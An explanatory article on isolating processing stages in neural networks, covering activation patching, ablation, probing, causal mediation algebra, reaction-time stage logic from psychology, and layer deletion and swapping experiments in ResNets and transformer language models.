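# Isolating processing stages in neural networks with controlled perturbations and counterfactual inputs

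## What a processing stage is and how a disturbance could reveal one

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of numerical operations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, want to know whether those operations fall into processing stages, in which each stage does its own job and passes a result to the next. To find out, they delete layers, design inputs that disturb one part of the computation, or copy internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and then look at what changes.

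Nobody designs processing stages into a neural network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A trained network might work in distinct steps. It might also do one job in several places at once, or spread the job so widely that any division into steps is arbitrary.

### How a transformer computes

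Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that teaches these methods to beginners. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position.

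A stack of layers then updates the stream, each layer in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, each bringing information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The network then normalises the logits into probabilities for the next token.

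What matters most for the experiments is that every step adds to the stream instead of replacing it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its output. The formula omits the rescaling that real transformers apply to the vector before each step. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made this way of writing a transformer standard in the field.

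To see what the plus signs do, write f1 and f2 for what two successive layers add. The stream after both is

h(2) = h(0) + f1(h(0)) + f2(h(0) + f1(h(0)))

The starting vector h(0) appears in the result both by itself and inside the input to f2. Without f1, the second layer would therefore still receive h(0), whereas in a strict pipeline, where the result is f2(f1(h(0))), it would have nothing sensible to work on. Information can therefore skip any component. *The Residual Expansion*, an essay on this rewriting, traces the idea to ResNets, an earlier family of image networks. The same property complicates every intervention, because information that bypasses the changed component still comes from the original input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats this problem formally.

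### Stages are not layers

A processing stage is a part of a computation that has its own function, uses the result of an earlier part, and can be altered without changing what that earlier part does. A layer is a block that the network's designers repeated dozens of times, and it need not correspond to a stage. A network might take ten layers to work out which landmark a phrase names, and any of those layers might also process grammar.

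The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001) made the same distinction for minds and brains in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. He defines a stage as a function that occupies a stretch of time, so a flow chart of stages is not a circuit diagram of the machinery. For example, someone reading a badly printed word forms a first interpretation, then repeats the same process using that interpretation as a guide. The flow chart shows these steps as two boxes, even though the circuit diagram may have only one.

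One part of the definition needs almost no evidence in a network, because within a single pass information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Altering layer 20, for example, cannot change what layer 10 did. For the rest, a researcher has to show that the supposed stage has its own function and that it uses the earlier part's result rather than the copy of the input that the residual stream still carries.

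### Reaction times and separate modifiability

In 1868, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to isolate stages of mental processing by timing people on pairs of tasks that he supposed differed by one mental operation. If Task 1 requires process A, and Task 2 requires A followed by B, then subtracting the first reaction time from the second gives the duration of B. This method assumes that adding B leaves A unchanged, which is known as pure insertion. The two tasks alone cannot test this assumption. Deleting a component from a neural network to learn what it does requires a similar assumption, that removing the component leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

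Sternberg's alternative was to stay within one task and look for factors, meaning experimental manipulations, that each affect one part only. Two processes A and B are modules, in his sense, if each can change while the other stays the same. The evidence is a pair of factors F and G such that F changes A and leaves B alone, while G changes B and leaves A alone. He called this criterion separate modifiability. When the only measurement is total reaction time, and A and B run one after the other, the total is

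RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

so the effect of F should be the same whatever the level of G.

For example, suppose people take 400 ms to identify a digit by pressing a key, printing the digit faintly adds 50 ms, and requiring a more complicated key press adds 30 ms.

| Illustrative reaction times | Simple key press | Complicated key press |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 430 ms |
| Faint digit | 450 ms | 480 ms if the stages are separate and serial |

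If the stages are separate and serial, the two difficulties together should add 80 ms. If they add 120 ms instead, the delay from one difficulty depends on whether the other is present. *Reading Aloud*, an article on stage models of word reading, gives the usual inference from such an interaction, which is that the two factors affect at least one stage in common.

Real data can come very close to the additive pattern. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes an experiment by Smulders and colleagues in which a digit told people which hand to use. Degrading the digit added 34 ms to the reaction time, and requiring three keystrokes instead of one added 25 ms. The interaction was 2 ms, with a standard error of 5 ms. The experimenters also recorded the moment when activity over the motor cortex first favoured one hand, and used it to split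 the reaction time in two. Degrading the digit added 34 ms before that moment and 1 ms after it. The extra keystrokes added 4 ms before it and 21 ms after. This is stronger evidence than the total reaction time alone, because each part is measured separately.

Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, says that additivity supports the hypothesis of stages without implying it. Other models can produce nearly the same total reaction times, including cascade models, in which successive processes overlap in time. But all the alternatives he knew of still contained distinct processes that different factors affect selectively, so there is more reason to doubt that the processes run one after another than that they exist.

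Sternberg cautioned that an experimenter with precise enough data can demonstrate modularity but never its absence, because the right manipulation may be one that nobody has tried. Repeated failure should only make the proposed division less plausible. A claim that an effect is absent also needs an error bar. In another experiment that Sternberg reports, an apparently negligible effect of 2.5 ms was compatible with a true effect as large as 15 ms.

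Reaction time is not a useful measure for a standard transformer, which runs the same sequence of layers on easy and hard prompts. The logic of selective effects still applies, but researchers look for changes in the output or internal activity instead. They can also rerun the identical network as often as they like.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for a related pattern, called a double dissociation, in patients with brain damage. Damage in one place impairs Task 1 and spares Task 2, while damage in another place does the reverse. A single dissociation, where only one of these effects is found, is weaker evidence of separate processes because performance on the impaired task might fail first just because that task is harder.

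*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, which is direct evidence that one layer can serve several functions.

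It is less clear what this implies about stages. Language neurons also appeared in the early layers, and Han and colleagues suggest that the models parse the text first and reason about the result afterwards. But disabling the language neurons reduced performance on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. If reasoning depends on the parsed text, disrupting parsing should impair reasoning too. The disabled neurons may handle details such as subject-verb agreement, which reasoning problems don't require, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they do.

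Sternberg objected that dissociating two tasks shows that they depend on different things somewhere, but reveals little about how the process behind either task divides into parts. He also noted a dispute over whether damage to a network with no modules can produce double dissociations. Plaut had claimed in 1995 that it can, and Bullinaria and Chater replied that this happens only in relatively small networks. Dissociations in large models are also not always clean. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged models with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, and finds both circuits for distinct language functions and heavily entangled deficits.

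### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Experiments inside a network usually start from a pair of inputs. The clean input is one on which the network shows the behaviour under study, such as continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual input, which many papers call "corrupted", differs in one chosen respect that changes the right answer or some intermediate value. In this example it could be "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". A component is any part of the network a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer, an attention head or an MLP, and its activation is its numerical output on a given input.

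| Term | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component's contribution by substituting zero, an average, or a value from another input | Set one MLP's output to zero during "The Eiffel Tower is in" and see whether "Paris" survives |
| Patching | Replaces an activation in one run with the same component's activation from a run on another input | Exchange one attention head's output between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum runs |
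| Noising | Patches a counterfactual activation into the clean run | Insert a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and see whether "Paris" is lost |
| Denoising | Patches a clean activation into the counterfactual run | Insert an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run and see whether "Paris" appears |
| Logit difference | Subtracts the score of a chosen wrong answer from the score of the right one | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |

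The terms overlap a little because ablation with a value from a counterfactual input is the same operation as noising. The choice of substitute matters a good deal. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that treats components as links in a causal chain, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn that zeros, added noise and values from other inputs make different components appear important.

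Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching from a well-chosen counterfactual prompt is more informative than zeroing an activation. An activation on "The Colosseum is in" may encode the language of the text, the identity of the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing it destroys all three. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" changes which attribute the network has to recall. Each pair of prompts therefore isolates one variable, much like Sternberg's factors, and the experiment cannot detect whatever both prompts share.

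If noising a component breaks the behaviour, that component was necessary for the behaviour in that run. If denoising a component restores the behaviour, the restored activation was sufficient to bring it back in the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logit of "Paris" is 5 higher than that of "Rome" in the clean run and 4 lower in the counterfactual run. If a denoising patch brings the difference to +2, it has moved the output 6 of the 9 units between the two runs, or two thirds of the way. Anything that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit difference as a measure partly because it can also detect components that push against the right answer.

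### Reading information out is not enough

A simpler approach is to record the network's activations without disturbing it, then train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some property from them. If the probe succeeds at layer 10, the information is present there. This doesn't show that later layers use the information, because the probe is trained separately and may pick up a signal that has no effect on the network's output.

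Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe can decode information from a token even where changing that token does not affect the network's answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into tiles and treats each tile as a token, to count between one and ten objects. The answer comes from the final state of an additional summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

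The tiles that contained objects gave the opposite mismatch. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from them poorly. But when Huang and Chang copied the activation of one of these tiles from a two-object image into a one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The object in that tile was present in both images. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tiles with over 90% accuracy, but patching them did not change the answer.

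*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. The study split activations into features and compared those that a probe relied on with those that affected the model's behaviour. Ablating features used by both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number used only by the probe.

Interventions have the opposite weakness. The tile experiment shows that the middle-layer activation affects the answer, but not what the activation represents, and with larger counts the patches often failed to restore the full number. Huang and Chang combine both kinds of evidence into what they call a preliminary account, in which early layers process each object locally, attention then builds up the count from the object tiles, and the summary token determines the answer at the end. Probes alone would have placed the summary token's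 role in the answer too early.

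## What an intervention can and cannot establish in theory

Patching compares runs of the same network. With one component and one pair of inputs, there are four possible runs, because the component's activation can come from either input and so can the rest of the network's activations. Noising compares two of these runs and denoising compares the other two. The two methods can give different estimates of how much the component matters, and the difference has an exact formula. The same algebra shows why patching two parts separately does not reveal their order, and why different mechanisms can produce identical patching results.

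### The four runs

Here a is the clean input, a' is the counterfactual input, M is the component, and Y is the measured output, such as a logit difference. Y(a', M(a)) is the output on the counterfactual input when the researcher sets M to its activation on the clean input. The table continues the invented "Paris" versus "Rome" example and adds one number for the noising run.

| Run | Input | Activation of M | Logit difference |
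|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean | +5 |
| Y(a', M(a)), denoising | Counterfactual | Clean | +2 |
| Y(a, M(a')), noising | Clean | Counterfactual | +1 |
| Y(a') | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | −4 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* takes its definitions from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

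| Quantity | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a') | 9 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE), which denoising measures | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 6 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE), which noising measures | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 4 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE), from changing everything except M | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 5 |

Denoising credits the component with 6 of the 9 units, and noising credits it with 4. Neither is a measurement error. Both experiments switch M between the same two activations, but the rest of the network runs on the counterfactual input in one case and on the clean input in the other. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the interaction:

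INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

In the example this is 5 − 2 − 1 − 4 = −2, so the component matters less when the rest of the network has the clean input. Rearranging gives NIE = PIE + INT. The total effect splits into three parts, TE = PIE + PDE + INT, which in the example is 9 = 6 + 5 − 2.

Sternberg applied the same subtraction to reaction times. For the digit and the key press, it gave 480 − 450 − 430 + 400 = 0, so the two delays were additive. Here the two factors are the component's activation and the input to the rest of the network.

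Papers can be confusing to compare because they use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the term for the quantity that denoising measures. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* follows a later convention and uses it for the quantity that noising measures.

### Why every component has a bypass

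The interaction would vanish if all the information about the input had to pass through M, because patching M would then be equivalent to changing the input. In a transformer this never happens with a single attention head or MLP. The residual stream just after the component is a sum,

z = r + h

where h is the component's own output and r is everything that went around it. For an attention head, r contains the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP, r is the stream after the attention step. A patch replaces h and leaves r as it was, so the later layers receive a mixture of two inputs.

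Let Ψ stand for everything the network does to z afterwards, ending in the measured output. Let δM be the change in h between the two inputs, and δB the change in r. If z' is the stream on the counterfactual input, the four runs give

INT = Ψ(z' + δM + δB) − Ψ(z' + δM) − Ψ(z' + δB) + Ψ(z')

If Ψ only multiplied z by constants and added a constant, all the terms would cancel. If z were a single number and Ψ squared it, the result would be 2 × δM × δB. The general formula has the same shape:

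INT = δMᵀ H δB

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which describes how sharply Ψ curves, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ in that region)

The interaction can therefore be large only if changing the input changes the component a lot, changes its bypass a lot, or reaches a region where the later computation is strongly nonlinear. It is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output are additive.

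This gives researchers a reason to choose inputs that differ very little. In GPT-2 models, noising and denoising rank the attention heads almost identically when one word changes between singular and plural (correlation 0.996), but the correlation falls as low as 0.10 on a task whose inputs differ more. However, a close pair shows only that the effects are nearly additive for that small change. A larger change may still expose a strong dependence between the same parts.

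### AND and OR

Two toy networks show the interaction at its most extreme. Each has a component m and a bypass b, both equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. The AND network outputs 1 only if both are 1, while the OR network outputs 1 if at least one is. A third network outputs the sum of m and b, for comparison.

| | Y = m AND b | Y = m OR b | Y = m + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run (m = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
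| Denoising run (m = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising run (m = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run (m = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect, PIE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising effect, NIE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| INT | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND network, noising m shows that it is essential, but denoising m alone has no effect because the answer also requires b. In the OR network, noising m has no effect because b still produces the answer, but denoising m shows that it can produce the answer alone. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would miss m in one of the networks. Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR structures to explain why the two methods differ, and INT quantifies the difference.

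Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, because two causes are present and either would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because it usually counts something as a cause only if the effect disappears without it. In the OR network, neither m nor b passes that test, although the output depends on them. Patching both together would reveal this, but the researcher has to think to try that pair.

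The sign of INT does not reliably identify the kind of circuit in a real network. A positive interaction can mean that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, as in the AND network. It can also arise when a component shifts the output towards the wrong answer and other components partly cancel that shift on the clean input. The size and sign of PIE help distinguish these cases.

### Testing which part comes first

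Suppose a researcher thinks that part A of a network computes an intermediate result, which part B uses to determine the output. Disturbing A and B separately cannot confirm this order.

In a toy chain, B copies A and the output copies B. All three are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. If the researcher sets A to 0 on the clean input, B and the output also become 0. If the researcher sets only B to 0, the output still becomes 0, even though A remains 1. The two effects are identical because setting A to 0 changes the output by making B 0, which the second intervention does directly.

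The remedy is to disturb one part while holding the other at its clean value. In the table, the clean output is 1 in every network.

| Network | Disturb A only | Disturb B only | Disturb A, hold B clean | Disturb B, hold A clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B, and B sets the output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B feeds A, and A sets the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The output needs both A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

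The first two columns are the same for all three networks, and only the held runs differ between the networks. If A feeds B, holding B at its clean value protects the output from a disturbance in A, but holding A at its clean value does not protect the output from a disturbance in B.

When every component of A is in an earlier layer than every component of B, the second network is impossible in a single pass, and A stays clean when the researcher disturbs B. The researcher still needs to hold B clean when disturbing A, because A might also send information to the output by another route. When A and B are groups of components spread over overlapping layers, the researcher can learn something both from disturbing A while holding B clean and from disturbing B while holding A clean.

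For an actual network, the full test has four steps:

1. Run the clean input and record the activations of A and B.
2. Patch a counterfactual activation into A and let B recompute. Record B's new activation and the output.
3. Repeat the patch to A, but force B to keep its clean activation.
4. Leave A clean and force B to take the activation recorded in step 2.

If A acts only through B, step 3 restores the clean output and step 4 reproduces the disturbed output from step 2. Step 4 also distinguishes this case from redundancy, where B copies A but the output needs only one of them. Holding B clean in step 3 restores the output in both cases. With redundancy, though, the output stays clean in step 4 because A is still clean, so B cannot be the only route.

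Using the recorded activation in step 4 also avoids the mistake of treating two separate patching results as proof of a causal chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so B may depend on A, and the output on B, without the output depending on A. For example, suppose the output is 1 whenever B is above zero. Disturbing A moves B from 1 to 2, which leaves the output unchanged, even though setting B to 0 would change it.

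The result also depends on how much of the network the researcher includes in B. If B is the entire residual stream at a later layer, at every token position, then holding B at its clean value always restores the output, however A is disturbed, because the layers after B receive no other input. The test is informative only when information could reach the output without passing through B. The network may also never produce a disturbed A together with a clean B without intervention, so the later layers may respond to this combination in unusual ways.

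### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) treat this problem geometrically. They ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Researchers often assume it would when they explain circuits by combining measurements made one head at a time.

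In a simplified case, the output of part A is one number, a, and the output of part B is another, b. Each state of the two parts is then a point on a plane, and the clean run is the point (a₀, b₀). Suppose that b = ma + c, a straight line. Patching A and letting B recompute moves the point along that line. Patching B alone moves it along the vertical line a = a₀. A patch to a single site (a place where the researcher intervenes) can therefore reach only the states on these two lines.

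Now consider the product

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero everywhere on the vertical line, and the second is zero everywhere on the sloping one. Adding any multiple of g to a hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b therefore leaves its predictions for every single-site patch unchanged, so no amount of single-site data can distinguish the new hypothesis from the original.

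For example, in the toy chain, a₀ = 1 and B copies A, so g = (a − 1)(b − a). One hypothesis is that the output equals b, and a rival hypothesis is that it equals b + g.

| Experiment | a | b | Output if Y = b | Output if Y = b + (a − 1)(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, hold B clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

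At these four points, the rival behaves exactly like a network that needs both A and B. The invisible term therefore distinguishes a chain from an AND. The held run reveals this term because it tests the point (0, 1), which lies off both lines.

To measure how much single-site patching can miss, Kadu and colleagues consider all hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 independent coefficients. Patching one site tests it along a single line, where it reduces to a cubic in one variable with 4 coefficients. The two lines share the clean point, so together they supply 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 constraints and leave 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and only 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined. Patching more sites one at a time produces more data, but the space of possible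 interactions grows faster.

If the researcher holds B at its clean value, b₀, whenever A changes, the experiment cannot detect a different product, (a − a₀)(b − b₀), because it is zero in every run. Setting all the sites at once to every combination of four values per site is enough to settle every cubic hypothesis. This takes 16 runs for two sites and 1,024 for five.

These percentages apply to idealised connections, and Kadu and colleagues state that they have not shown that any full transformer contains exactly invisible mechanisms. The results depend heavily on the type of connection. If B responds to A through a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, the simplest invisible term has degree five. If B responds through a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial term is completely invisible.

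In trained networks, the practical problem with single-site patching is weak evidence. Kadu and colleagues recorded 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, and single-site patching had at least some sensitivity to a cubic hypothesis in all of them. But in 171 runs, patching both sites together made the interaction predicted by the connection over ten times more visible, in mean square. These results do not imply that interactions are usually large. In tests on twelve well-studied pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction was typically under 3% of the later head's effect, which single-site patching alone could not have established.

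### Henson's objection to additive reaction times

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with reaction times. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) objected that additive effects do not establish separate stages, because a single module can produce them too.

In the earlier example, a faint digit adds 50 ms and a complicated key press adds 30 ms. If a single process handled the whole task and its duration rose in proportion to the total difficulty, the two difficulties together would add 80 ms, exactly as they would with two separate stages. Henson acknowledged that Sternberg had not made the mistake of treating additive effects as proof of separate stages, but worried that other researchers would.

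Interactions are no more decisive, because they depend on the scale of measurement. Researchers rarely know how a measure such as reaction time relates to the underlying process, and Henson assumed only that the relation is monotonic, meaning it never changes direction. A curved but monotonic relation can make additive effects look like an interaction, or hide a real one. If the process itself is also nonlinear, a single module can produce even a crossover interaction, in which one factor reverses the effect of the other.

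In neural networks too, whether two parts appear to interact can depend on how the output is measured. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 0 on the counterfactual input, and that the component and its bypass each add 2. The four values are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so INT is 0. If we convert these values into the probability of "Paris" when "Rome" is the only alternative, they become 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and INT is −0.28. The network is the same, but the two parts appear to contribute independently when we measure logit differences and to be partly redundant when we measure probabilities. Researchers who make a claim about interaction therefore have to name their measure and give a reason for using it.

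Henson's solution is to take at least two measurements of each condition. Suppose both measurements rise from the first level of an experimental factor to the second, but one rises and the other falls from the second level to the third. A single module cannot produce this pattern, called a reversed association, if both measurements are monotonic functions of its output. The first change shows that the measurements rise or fall together when the output changes, so one could not later rise while the other fell. Henson also accepted selective effects as evidence against a single module, where each of two factors affects a different measurement, much like those in the motor cortex recordings, provided that each factor really has no effect on the other measurement.

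Even then, the location of the modules is uncertain. Two brain regions might perform the same operation on inputs that earlier regions processed differently. If information flows in one direction, a reversed association shows only that at least two different modules exist somewhere in the measured regions or before them. Brain scanners may not detect the earlier activity that would settle the matter. In an artificial network, researchers can record and change every earlier activation, so they are much better placed to locate the modules.

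### What different kinds of evidence license

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state exactly which causal question they have answered. They use Pearl's ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs by the evidence needed to answer them. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
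|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does an activation correlate with refusal? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change refusal? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions" | "This is the refusal mechanism", or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, would a different activation have led to refusal? | "For this run, the change would have caused refusal" | The same claim about other prompts |

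Evidence from the right rung may still fit several explanations. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines its value. Hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. The chain and its rival are in the same class as long as the researcher patches A and B separately, but the held run distinguishes them. Joshi and colleagues think researchers should state which alternatives their experiments have excluded instead of announcing that they have found "the" circuit.

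Joshi and colleagues give patching as an example. If changing a set of components changes the behaviour, those components offer a way to control it. But the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour needs those components or that no other set would do, and both must be true for them to be called the mechanism. They recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards establishing these claims.

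A review of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method justified. Language models classified the claims, and people checked some of the classifications. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

Joshi and colleagues' most disputable claim is that ordinary patching reaches only the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention, and not the third, counterfactuals. Pearl breaks answering a counterfactual question into three steps: infer the hidden circumstances of the case that actually occurred, change one variable, and work out what follows with those circumstances unchanged. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs the middle step but lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

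A critic can reply that neural networks remove the usual difficulty with counterfactuals. A researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot go back and give the same patient a different drug at the same moment. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network's own computation as the causal model, in which the input determines every internal value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise finds no randomness left once the researcher has chosen the input and the intervention. The researcher then has no hidden circumstances to infer. Joshi and colleagues' own formula for necessity compares the network's output on a prompt before and after setting a component to zero, and anyone with access to the network can compute both outputs.

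Chatbots usually add randomness by sampling each token from the predicted probabilities, but the logits for a given text are computed before that step. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the rungs collapse for questions that condition only on the prompt. Counterfactual and observed distributions take the same form in a language model, although they still mean different things.

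A patch can show what a network would have computed on a given prompt under a particular change. But the question "what if A had been different?" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies whether B is recomputed or keeps its value from the clean run. Removing a component is just as ambiguous until the researcher chooses a substitute activation. Rerunning the network cannot settle these choices, and it cannot show that the result holds on untested prompts or that no other mechanism would fit.

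A more practical reply, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), is to judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen tasks, without requiring a unique account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in real use. An intervention that works may be enough for someone who wants to increase refusals on familiar kinds of prompt, but someone who claims that A feeds B is making a claim about the mechanism and has to run the experiments in which a chain and the alternative explanations would give different results.

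## Removing, skipping and reordering whole layers

The simplest way to intervene on a network is to delete a whole layer and measure how the output changes. This requires no counterfactual input or theory of what the layer does. In a strict pipeline, deleting or reordering layers should ruin the output. Networks with a residual stream mostly keep working after either change, and researchers disagree about what that implies for processing stages.

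### Deleting blocks from image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two image classifiers. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design with no residual stream. The other was a ResNet with 54 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. Deleting any single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. Even deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution did only modest damage. The ResNet had not been trained with blocks missing.

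Their explanation extends the expanded sum for two layers to n blocks. A path through the network can enter or bypass each block, so there are 2^n paths. Deleting a block from the ResNet removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG cuts its only path. After losing 10 of its 54 blocks, the ResNet still had 2^44 paths and misclassified only about 20% of images.

The error also rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of them. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of separate models that vote on the answer, where removing a few models changes little. In a 110-layer network, over 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came through shorter paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers).

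The deletion results don't fully support the comparison with an ensemble. The term f2(h(0) + f1(h(0))) splits into f2(h(0)) + f2(f1(h(0))) only if f2 is linear. Real blocks are not linear, so the paths mix inside every block instead of contributing separately to the output. But the experiment does rule out a strict pipeline in which every block needs the exact output of the previous block.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

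In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They also swapped adjacent layers, so that layer 4, for example, ran before layer 3. The wider study, revised in 2025, covers 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of its measurements use a million tokens of ordinary text.

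They used two main measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the most likely next token stays the same. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities p with the altered probabilities q over the whole vocabulary:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the intact network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2, and the altered network gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is about 0.09, although the top prediction is still "Paris". A network can therefore keep its top predictions while its probabilities shift a good deal.

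When Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, the models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range cannot include results for the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left probability spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the layers between, the models tolerated both interventions, and swapping did less harm than deleting. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute (give the same result in either order), but they say that this needs further experiments.

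Deleting a layer here means zero-ablating it, which can leave the stream in a state that the network never normally reaches. The damage from deleting the first layer may therefore come both from losing its function and from disrupting later layers, which then receive raw token vectors.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, ordered by depth.

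| Proposed stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Failure when the first layer is deleted or swapped; early attention heads favour nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens shows predictions forming; neurons that promote specific tokens appear |
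| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens appear; MLP outputs grow; repeating late layers makes predictions more confident |

The logit lens is a way to look at a prediction before the network has finished it. A researcher takes the residual stream after some middle layer and feeds it straight into the final unembedding step:

early prediction = softmax(unembed(normalise(h(l))))

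Applying the unembedding step to the output of layer l is the same as deleting every layer after l. Lad and colleagues found that the resulting predictions have high entropy, meaning that they are spread over many tokens, until about halfway through the network. The entropy then falls, and the early prediction moves steadily closer to the final one. A high-entropy early prediction may mean that the network has not formed a prediction yet, or that it holds one in a format that the unembedding step cannot convert.

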